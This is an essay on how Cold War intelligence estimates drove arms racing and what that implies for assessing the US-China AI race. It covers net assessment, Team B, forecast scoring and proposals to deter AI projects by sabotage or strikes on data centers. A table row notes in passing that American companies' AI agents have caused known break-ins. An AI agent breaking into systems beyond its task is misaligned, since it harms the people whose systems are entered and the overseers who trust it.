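But McNamara's account leaves out domestic politics. Air Force leaders wanted several thousand Minutemen, and Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House aides argued in 1961 that 450 Minutemen would do as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without "getting murdered". The story is secondhand, but if it is true, a lower estimate of Soviet plans might not have reduced the order much.

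Politics also affected the 1967 speech. In it, McNamara announced a limited missile defense, even though he had advised President Johnson against deploying one. Documents published by the State Department record him telling Johnson that deployment was wrong, even if Congress might "crucify" him for saying so.

### The suspected missile defense at Tallinn

In the early 1960s American satellites photographed unfamiliar launch sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. In November 1964 Moscow paraded a new missile, which the announcer said could intercept ballistic missiles "at great distances". According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, American analysts accepted this claim but couldn't tell whether the missile belonged at Tallinn. The Soviets were also building larger sites of a different design around Moscow, and the analysts didn't know which missile those would use either.

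If the Tallinn sites could stop missiles, the Soviet Union might have been building a defense for the whole country. Most of the agencies came to think the sites were for shooting down aircraft. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that they were more confident than the evidence allowed. The majority was right, and the missile from the parade was meant to defend only Moscow.

The United States developed *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles* (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. They are a cheap way to overwhelm a defense. If 100 missiles each carry three warheads, the defender needs at least 300 interceptors instead of 100. Supporters of MIRVs cited Soviet missile defenses, and the uncertainty over the Tallinn system strengthened their case.

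But the Air Force also wanted more warheads because its list of Soviet targets was growing, and MIRVs let it add warheads without adding missiles. In a 1975 book, the political scientist Ted Greenwood traced the decision to several groups that wanted MIRVs for different reasons. So the Tallinn sites were probably one cause among several.

By 1969 the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger Soviet missile defense than its intelligence agencies expected. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a secret paper from that year, argued that the United States therefore had little need for intelligence on Soviet missile defenses, except about a few moves that could significantly change the American position, such as giving the Tallinn system the ability to stop missiles. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, when most analysts no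 longer thought that Tallinn was a missile defense. In 1972 the two countries agreed to strict limits on missile defenses, but the United States went on adding warheads.

The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in 1974. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), it was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and some American projections were that it would have up to 14,000 by the mid-1980s. It declared about 6,600 in 1990. American planners had helped create the threat they now overestimated, though Soviet engineers might have developed MIRVs anyway.

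### The German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which received $6,000 for research in its first year. The American effort became serious only after a British report in 1941 argued that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Fear of Germany made the project urgent, but the project moved slowly while officials doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war.

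The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, but it was mistaken. By mid-1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small. British intelligence concluded in early 1944 that Germany had no large program, but the Americans weren't ready to rely on that.

The Allies sent a unit code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one. In the spring of 1945 the unit captured the leading German scientists and their unfinished reactor, which confirmed his view.

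The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. Few of his colleagues knew what Alsos had found, so their staying is only weak evidence of what they would have chosen if they had known. Their superiors had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, and it had spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since his first weeks in charge.

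### When the estimates were too low

Governments also speed up when a rival turns out to be further ahead than they thought. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 surprised American intelligence. A CIA report written three weeks later still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet test. President Truman approved expanding bomb production in October and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Officials had been discussing both steps before the Soviet test, but the test made them much harder to refuse.

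American intelligence overestimated the danger of a Soviet attack during the same years in which it underestimated the Soviet bomb project. CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a series of worst-case estimates from 1946 to 1952 of when the Soviet Union could attack the West. The date was usually 18 months to two years away, and it kept moving later as the years passed.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known challenge to the idea that Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union. In 1974 he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, most of them from defense secretaries' annual reports in the 1960s, with the numbers the Soviets later deployed. In 42 cases the Soviets deployed more than the top of the forecast range. McNamara said in 1965 that he saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. By the early 1970s they had about 1,500 ICBMs,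 and the Americans had 1,054.

Many of Wohlstetter's forecasts covered the same Soviet build-up in successive years, so a single misjudgment of Soviet aims could account for many of the errors. He counted missiles and bombers but not defenses such as the Tallinn system, which some agencies had overrated. Still, his figures show that secrecy does not always lead to high estimates. The missile gap had recently embarrassed the agencies, and they may have overcorrected.

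These low forecasts coincided with some restraint. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967 and didn't resume when the Soviet Union overtook it, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze the number of launchers. But the United States was adding warheads to its existing missiles, so launcher counts make it look more restrained than it was.

More recently, in November 2021, the Pentagon projected that China would have 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, far more than it had projected a year earlier. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, who was responsible for Air Force strategy and requirements, told The Washington Times (2021) that China had consistently built up its forces faster than Americans estimated. He added that the Soviets "didn't do that", though Wohlstetter's figures suggest that they did, at least in the 1960s. His claim about China was an impression rather than a count, and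 a faster Chinese build-up helped the Air Force's case for money. But the Pentagon later estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024, which supports that claim.

There is much less evidence for the comparable claim about AI. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". It didn't name an agency or say what any of them had forecast. Its Japanese example, a system from Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including American ones, so it may reveal little about Japan's own progress. The report may be right, but checking it would require the original forecasts.

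### Surprise and inflation

| Case | American estimate | What the United States did | After the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Too high | Began a crash program | Continued it |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Too low | Expanded production modestly | Ordered more bombs and hydrogen bomb work |
| Missile gap | Too high | Ordered more missiles, sooner | Ordered still more |
| Tallinn | Too high in some agencies | Developed MIRVs | Deployed them |
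| Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s | Too low | Stopped adding ICBMs | Kept the limit but added warheads |

In these cases, surprise seems to have driven racing at least as much as inflated estimates did. The two are hard to separate, because Sputnik came as a surprise and then made inflated forecasts more believable. An agency that kept its estimates low to avoid a race would risk causing a worse shock later.

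Learning that the rival was less of a threat than estimated did little to slow the programs. By then, each program had factories, supporters and additional purposes. An early overestimate may therefore do more harm than a later correction can undo. However, these five cases can't be used to judge how often a high estimate leads to a race, because they are all famous American cases, and alarms that led to nothing are less likely to be remembered.

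### What officials and companies cite for AI

American leaders often justify speed in AI by the need to win, without estimating how far China has got. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a rule on chip exports, saying it would have stifled American innovation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

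When officials do cite an estimate, whether it is high or low doesn't seem to make much difference to their case for speed. Trump has said that the United States is far ahead and shouldn't let China slow it down, while his adviser David Sacks has argued that China is too close for the country to risk heavy regulation. If officials use both a long lead and a short lead to justify speed, better intelligence about the lead won't change the policy.

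Companies cite China too, and they may gain from doing so. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow. In the same document it asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. The claim about DeepSeek was reasonable, but OpenAI would have wanted both even if DeepSeek had never existed.

### Where the missile-gap comparison fails

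Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared the AI race to the missile gap. A *Foreign Policy* article made the same comparison in October 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval. As Minval summarizes it, the article argues that Washington may be making a more basic mistake than it did in the 1950s, because it measures how good China's models are when Beijing cares more about how widely people use them. China's plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027, though it isn't clear what that figure would measure.

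According to the summary, the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 500 ICBMs by 1960, an earlier date than in the joint 1957 estimate, but the article's main argument doesn't depend on the date.

The comparison is a useful warning about forecasts based on what a rival could build, but it is less useful for explaining the race, because much of the money comes from companies competing for customers. In the 1950s, Convair could sell its Atlas missile only to the government, whereas American AI companies sell to businesses and the public, and CNAS (2026) finds that they are increasingly focused on revenue. If Washington learned that every Chinese developer was two years behind, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher,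 argues that companies are already cutting corners on safety because of commercial rivalry.

Estimates of China's AI program probably have more influence on decisions governments make themselves, such as export controls, military adoption and whether to require testing before release. They may also help companies resist regulation, so a false estimate could reduce safety even if it doesn't increase investment.

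The comparison also fails because a count of launchers could settle the dispute over the missile gap, but no similar count would show who is ahead in AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no clear finish line. It expects rivals to copy any form of AGI, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also puts China's lag at two to three months, which is shorter than most tests of released models suggest. If the race has no finish line, even a lag that short gives states less reason to hurry.

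### Attacking a program instead of outpacing it

A state that fears a rival's AI program could try to stop it instead of building faster. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that, by this reasoning, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone had superintelligence, so they would use force to prevent it. Each state, expecting this, would hold back.

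The threat works only if a state is much more likely to be attacked when it makes such a bid than when it doesn't, so its rivals must be able to tell whether it is making one. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore recommended more transparency between rivals and a clear understanding of which actions would provoke which response.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is making a secret bid, and suppose their government attacks whenever they raise the alarm. The error rates below are illustrative.

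| | Good visibility | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if there is a bid | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of an alarm if there is no bid | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 64% | 22% |

With good visibility, making a bid raises a state's risk of attack from 5 to 80 percent, which strongly discourages bids. With poor visibility, the risk rises only from 20 to 50 percent, and nearly four in five attacks would hit a state that had not made a bid. Closing cooperative channels could therefore weaken deterrence and make mistaken attacks more likely.

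James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, contends in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles, so a nuclear power would have much less reason to attack out of fear for its survival. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that a mistaken fear may be enough to prompt an attack, since leaders act on what they believe AGI can do. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. Their disagreement depends partly on whether a faster race would be open, and competition for a decisive lead gives both states reason to hide their work.

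States can attack data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private data centers. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, but the targets were commercial sites at known locations in a region already at war. The attack is therefore poor evidence that a state could find and stop a hidden training project, or do so against a nuclear power without starting a war.

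The idea got more attention that August, when Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* credits the report with a sentence about "kinetic attacks" using missiles and bombs. Neither sentence appears in the summary or introduction that CNAS published. The summary recommends that officials use a practice scenario to explore how and when Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI, which falls well short of recommending a strike. Both articles also portray Stokes as treating AGI as inevitable, although the report's introduction takes no position on whether it will emerge.

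Wilkins says Stokes wrote another remark, about working backwards from the technology to policy, but Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* says he made it at a public event the following week. At that event, Stokes also said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. That is a sensible question, because justifying a strike would take much stronger evidence than governments have usually relied on when building missiles.

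Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the idea might become American policy. A Chinese planner who took that warning seriously would have reason to bury or scatter data centers, which would make it harder for American analysts to tell what China was building. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a response that depends less on knowing the rival's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

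## Net assessment and other ways to discipline an estimate

American officials in the Cold War usually asked how many weapons the Soviet Union could have, and then ordered more of their own. Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND who later spent four decades at the Pentagon, thought this left out most of what mattered. His alternative, *net assessment*, compares both sides' strengths, weaknesses and likely interactions instead of listing the forces the rival might have.

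### Marshall's method

Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, argued that an analyst can estimate a country's power only relative to another country's. Comparing the size of two armies reveals little, because the outcome of a war also depends on geography, supply and leadership. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about equal to its own. Marshall even doubted that if country A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C.

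He preferred a study that had mapped how far into Asia the United States and China could each supply a given number of military units. Contrary to the usual view, the two could supply equal numbers at a point well inside the continent, even near India's northern border. Counting each side's divisions would not have shown this.

Marshall also wanted analysts to study how a rival's organizations behave. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed the growth of Soviet forces from 1945 to the early 1960s, and the record didn't fit most analysts' view that Soviet weapons were the product of a military doctrine. The atomic and missile programs began under Stalin, when Soviet military journals contained few new ideas. In the mid-1950s officers debated doctrine at length while their forces barely changed. Marshall concluded that Soviet policy came out of bargaining between bureaucracies,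 so a tank marshal who opposed spending on rockets was probably speaking for the tank forces.

Armed forces tend to answer bombers with bombers and missile defenses with missile defenses, which saves them from working out what would counter the rival best. Marshall called this the "symmetry syndrome" and saw it in arms control too. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces and the West wanted to monitor missiles and bombers. Each side tried to persuade the other to accept its priorities. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor its ground forces in return for monitoring their missiles.

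In a 1972 memorandum Marshall added that net assessment should diagnose the competition and not recommend force levels. This precaution is sensible because an analyst who has to justify a purchase has a reason to find a threat. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of his report on the arms race, likewise urges the United States to work out the nature of the competition and clarify its own goals.

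The missile gap shows how net assessment differs from other methods. A worst-case planner in 1960 would have prepared for 500 Soviet missiles, and a forecaster would have given a range of numbers for 1963. An analyst doing a net assessment would also have asked how long the SS-6 took to fuel, whether its launch sites could survive an attack, how many American bombers could take off in time, and what the program cost the Soviet economy. Marshall still used forecasts, but he thought current forces and budgets were a good guide for only four or five years. In AI, where a government can reassign chips quickly, that period is probably shorter.

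### The Office of Net Assessment

In March 1973 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973) began a program of national net assessments. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, President Nixon then approved a standing committee to run it. That October Marshall moved to the Pentagon to lead its new Office of Net Assessment (ONA), which he ran until January 2015.

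One of Marshall's early concerns was the burden of Soviet military spending, which the CIA had put at 6 to 8 percent of national output. He considered that far too low. In 1976 the agency raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent, mainly because it found that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had assumed. The revision meant that the Soviet economy was less efficient and under more strain than the CIA had thought, not that the Soviet Union had more missiles. Someone who looked only at the spending figure could have mistaken this evidence of weakness for evidence of a larger threat.

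Marshall also argued that American bombers were useful partly because the Soviet Union responded to them by spending heavily on air defense, which left less money for missiles to attack the United States. It is hard to know how much the Soviets would have spent on air defense anyway. His argument shows that net assessment doesn't necessarily slow an arms race, because a state can use it to choose the weapons that cost its rival the most to counter.

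Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) on March 13, 2025. His memorandum reassigned its staff and canceled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Independent reported that the Pentagon said it would develop a plan to rebuild the office around its own priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had accused ONA of wasting money, while Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, objected to the closure. Hegseth restored the office that October with less standing and a smaller budget. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), ONA's influence had always depended partly on the director's relationship with the defense secretary.

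The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million when it closed. CNAS (2025) credits it with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because most of the assessments are secret and the office's admirers mention only its successes. A public forecast from 1988, by a working group that Marshall co-chaired, was partly right. The group correctly expected China to have one of the world's largest economies by 2010, but wrongly expected the Soviet Union to still exist.

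The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* criticizes Marshall for consistently hedging. In 1999, after almost 20 years of studying how technology was changing war, he conceded that analysts still had no framework for judging the effects of information warfare. Early assessments also had technical problems. A 1974 memorandum released by the Department of Defense calls the measures in a naval assessment "still rather crude" and easy to attack. The Office of Net Assessment also had an institutional reason to find threats, because an office set up to look for future rivals would have little to do if it found none.

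### The Team B exercise

By 1975 some outside advisers to the president thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, as Wohlstetter had argued. They proposed that outside experts write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. One outside team examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another examined Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. A third examined Soviet aims, and "Team B" usually refers to this group.

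Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its ten members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. The organizers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of Soviet strategy than the intelligence agencies did.

Team B accused the agencies of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In its view, American analysts believed in deterrence and so assumed that Moscow did too. They counted weapons carefully but neglected what Soviet leaders and officers had written. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

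Its claims about weapons were more specific. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfires by early 1984. Some analysts believed this medium-range bomber could reach the United States. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had a system in service that could track submarines without using sound, and suggested that they might therefore have deployed one already. The CIA made a similar mistake when it took failed searches for Iraq's mobile laboratories as a sign that they were well hidden.

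The Soviet Union had about 235 Backfire bombers in 1984. Its navy fitted some submarines with wake-detecting sensors, but nothing it deployed is known to have endangered America's missile submarines. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. Two years later it concluded that American analysts had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet ICBMs.

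The evidence on Soviet aims is more mixed. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Office of Net Assessment. They found that Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. But the Soviet military had prepared seriously to fight a nuclear war, as Team B had said, and had not simply adopted American ideas about deterrence.

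Pipes defended the exercise in 1986, saying that it was meant to argue an alternative view and that a balanced team would have defeated that purpose. The agencies' estimates had also been too low in the 1960s, and their neglect of Soviet military writing was a weakness. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the episode in 1978 and criticized the choice of Team B's members from one side of the debate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that Team B's view of Soviet aims had since become respectable.

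The stronger objection to Team B is that nobody tested whether the agencies' estimates were too high. A CIA review in 1989 found that from 1974 to 1986 those estimates had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. Team B therefore pushed forecasts that were already too high even higher. A third team, asked to argue that the Soviet economy couldn't support such a build-up, would have had a better case than either Team B or the agencies. Team B's conclusions also leaked to newspapers within weeks, so a test of the evidence became a campaign argument about détente. A similar exercise on AI would need one team to argue that China is further behind than it looks and another to argue that it has secretly caught up.

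### Dissents, probabilities and scores

Recording dissents takes much less effort than organizing a rival team. On the missile gap and on Iraq, dissenting agencies were closer to the truth than the majority on central questions. But readers have to find the dissent and decide whom to believe. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read the whole 2002 estimate on Iraq. Those who did had no record of how often each agency had been right.

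Numerical probabilities make such a record possible and carry more information than phrases like "likely". Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. Rounding the numbers to the broad categories that agencies use made the forecasts less accurate.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

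The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an agency issues ten warnings about a rival, each with a probability of 80 percent, and three come true. Its score is 0.46. It would have scored 0.25 by giving every event a 50 percent chance, and 0.21 by giving every event a 30 percent chance.

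David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Most were accurate, and the analysts were generally less confident than their record justified. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence agencies habitually exaggerate, though many of the questions were probably easier to answer than whether a rival has a secret weapon.

Analysts can score a forecast only if the question has a deadline and a clear answer. "Is China racing?" has neither, but "Will CAISI's next estimate put the best Chinese open-weight model less than six months behind?" can be scored as soon as the estimate comes out. Because new AI models appear every few weeks, agencies could build a track record much faster than missile analysts could. A record on public models would still be weak evidence of how well the agencies can find hidden ones.

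Giving the likely case and the worst case separately, as Roger Hilsman requested in 1961, would prevent readers from confusing them, but it might not change what planners do. In the late 1960s the Pentagon had an explicit category for a "greater-than-expected threat", and planners used it to help justify MIRVs. A worst case is more useful if the analyst also gives its probability and explains what limits it.

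In Epoch AI's count of frontier AI chips, for example, known owners outside China have about 14 times as many as China. That ratio would fall to 3.5 if every untraced chip were in China. Even in this extreme case, China would be well behind in chips, unless many were missing from the count altogether.

### A short net assessment of American and Chinese AI

The following comparison uses the evidence from earlier sections.

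| Area | Comparison | Quality of evidence | What would change the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | United States far ahead, with about 16 times the computing power | Good for known chips, poor for hidden ones | A large secret stock, or mass production of advanced chips in China |
| Power | China generates about twice as much electricity | Good for national totals, fair for data centers | American chips standing idle for lack of power |
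| Talent | United States ahead in 2022, China gaining | Fair, but old | A new count of where top researchers work |
| Models | China a few months behind | Good for released models, poor for others | A gap on private tests much larger or smaller than before |
| Adoption | China probably ahead | Fair to poor | Surveys that measure use the same way in both countries |
| Security | Both exposed, with more for the United States to lose | Poor | Proof of stolen weights, or a lag that grows once copying stops |
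| Safety practice | American companies disclose more, but their agents have caused known break-ins | Fair for products, poor for training | Outside access to developers before release |

These areas affect one another. China can make little use of its extra electricity without more chips, and the United States needs power to run the chips it has. Good models are easier to steal or copy than the chips that trained them, so the American lead in models is less secure than the lead in chips. A company that trains a stronger model without protecting it may be helping its competitors.

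An estimate should also consider who builds and controls the computing power. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that many new Chinese data centers were unused, after local governments and investors had rushed to build them. Analysts who counted the buildings as part of a national plan would have overestimated both China's computing power and Beijing's control over it. The American government also has less control over computing power than the size of the industry suggests, because competing companies own most of it.

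Which country is ahead depends partly on the contest. In a cyber conflict next year, the quality and security of each country's best models would matter most, which favors the United States if it can keep its model weights from being stolen. In a ten-year competition for economic growth, adoption and electricity supply might matter more, which could favor China. Safety practices matter in both cases because an accident could harm either country, regardless of which was ahead.

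On this evidence, the United States is very likely ahead in the ability to train frontier models but probably behind in spreading AI through its economy. Its lead in models is vulnerable to theft and copying. Neither country's safety practices are visible enough to rank the two confidently.

A list of China's strengths would include electricity, a growing share of top researchers, popular open-weight models, widespread adoption and state funding. Each item would be accurate, but the list alone would suggest that China is about to overtake the United States and that Washington must build faster. The conclusion changes when the analyst adds China's shortage of chips and the weakness of American security, because building faster wouldn't stop a rival from copying the result. An analyst in Beijing who listed only American chips and investment would be misled in the same way.

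### Who assesses foreign AI for Washington

Most of the duties Congress has given American agencies on AI concern the systems they use themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the main ones. Section 1533 of the act creates a Pentagon team to set standards for the AI models the department develops or buys. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Other sections ban DeepSeek's products from Pentagon and intelligence systems, though the defense secretary can grant exceptions for research and evaluation.

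Section 1535 comes closest to requiring the study of rivals. It sets up a steering committee to shape the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI and to analyze how the technology develops. That work could cover Chinese programs, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't describe it as assessing foreign AI.

The executive branch has given more direct instructions. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to evaluate American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also asked the Pentagon and ODNI to keep comparing how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments had adopted AI.

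The plan called those comparisons "AI net assessments". They cover one of the seven areas in the table, and only within national security agencies. The plan doesn't give any single body the job of comparing all seven, and a president can change the plan without asking Congress. When the White House published it, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had been closed for four months.
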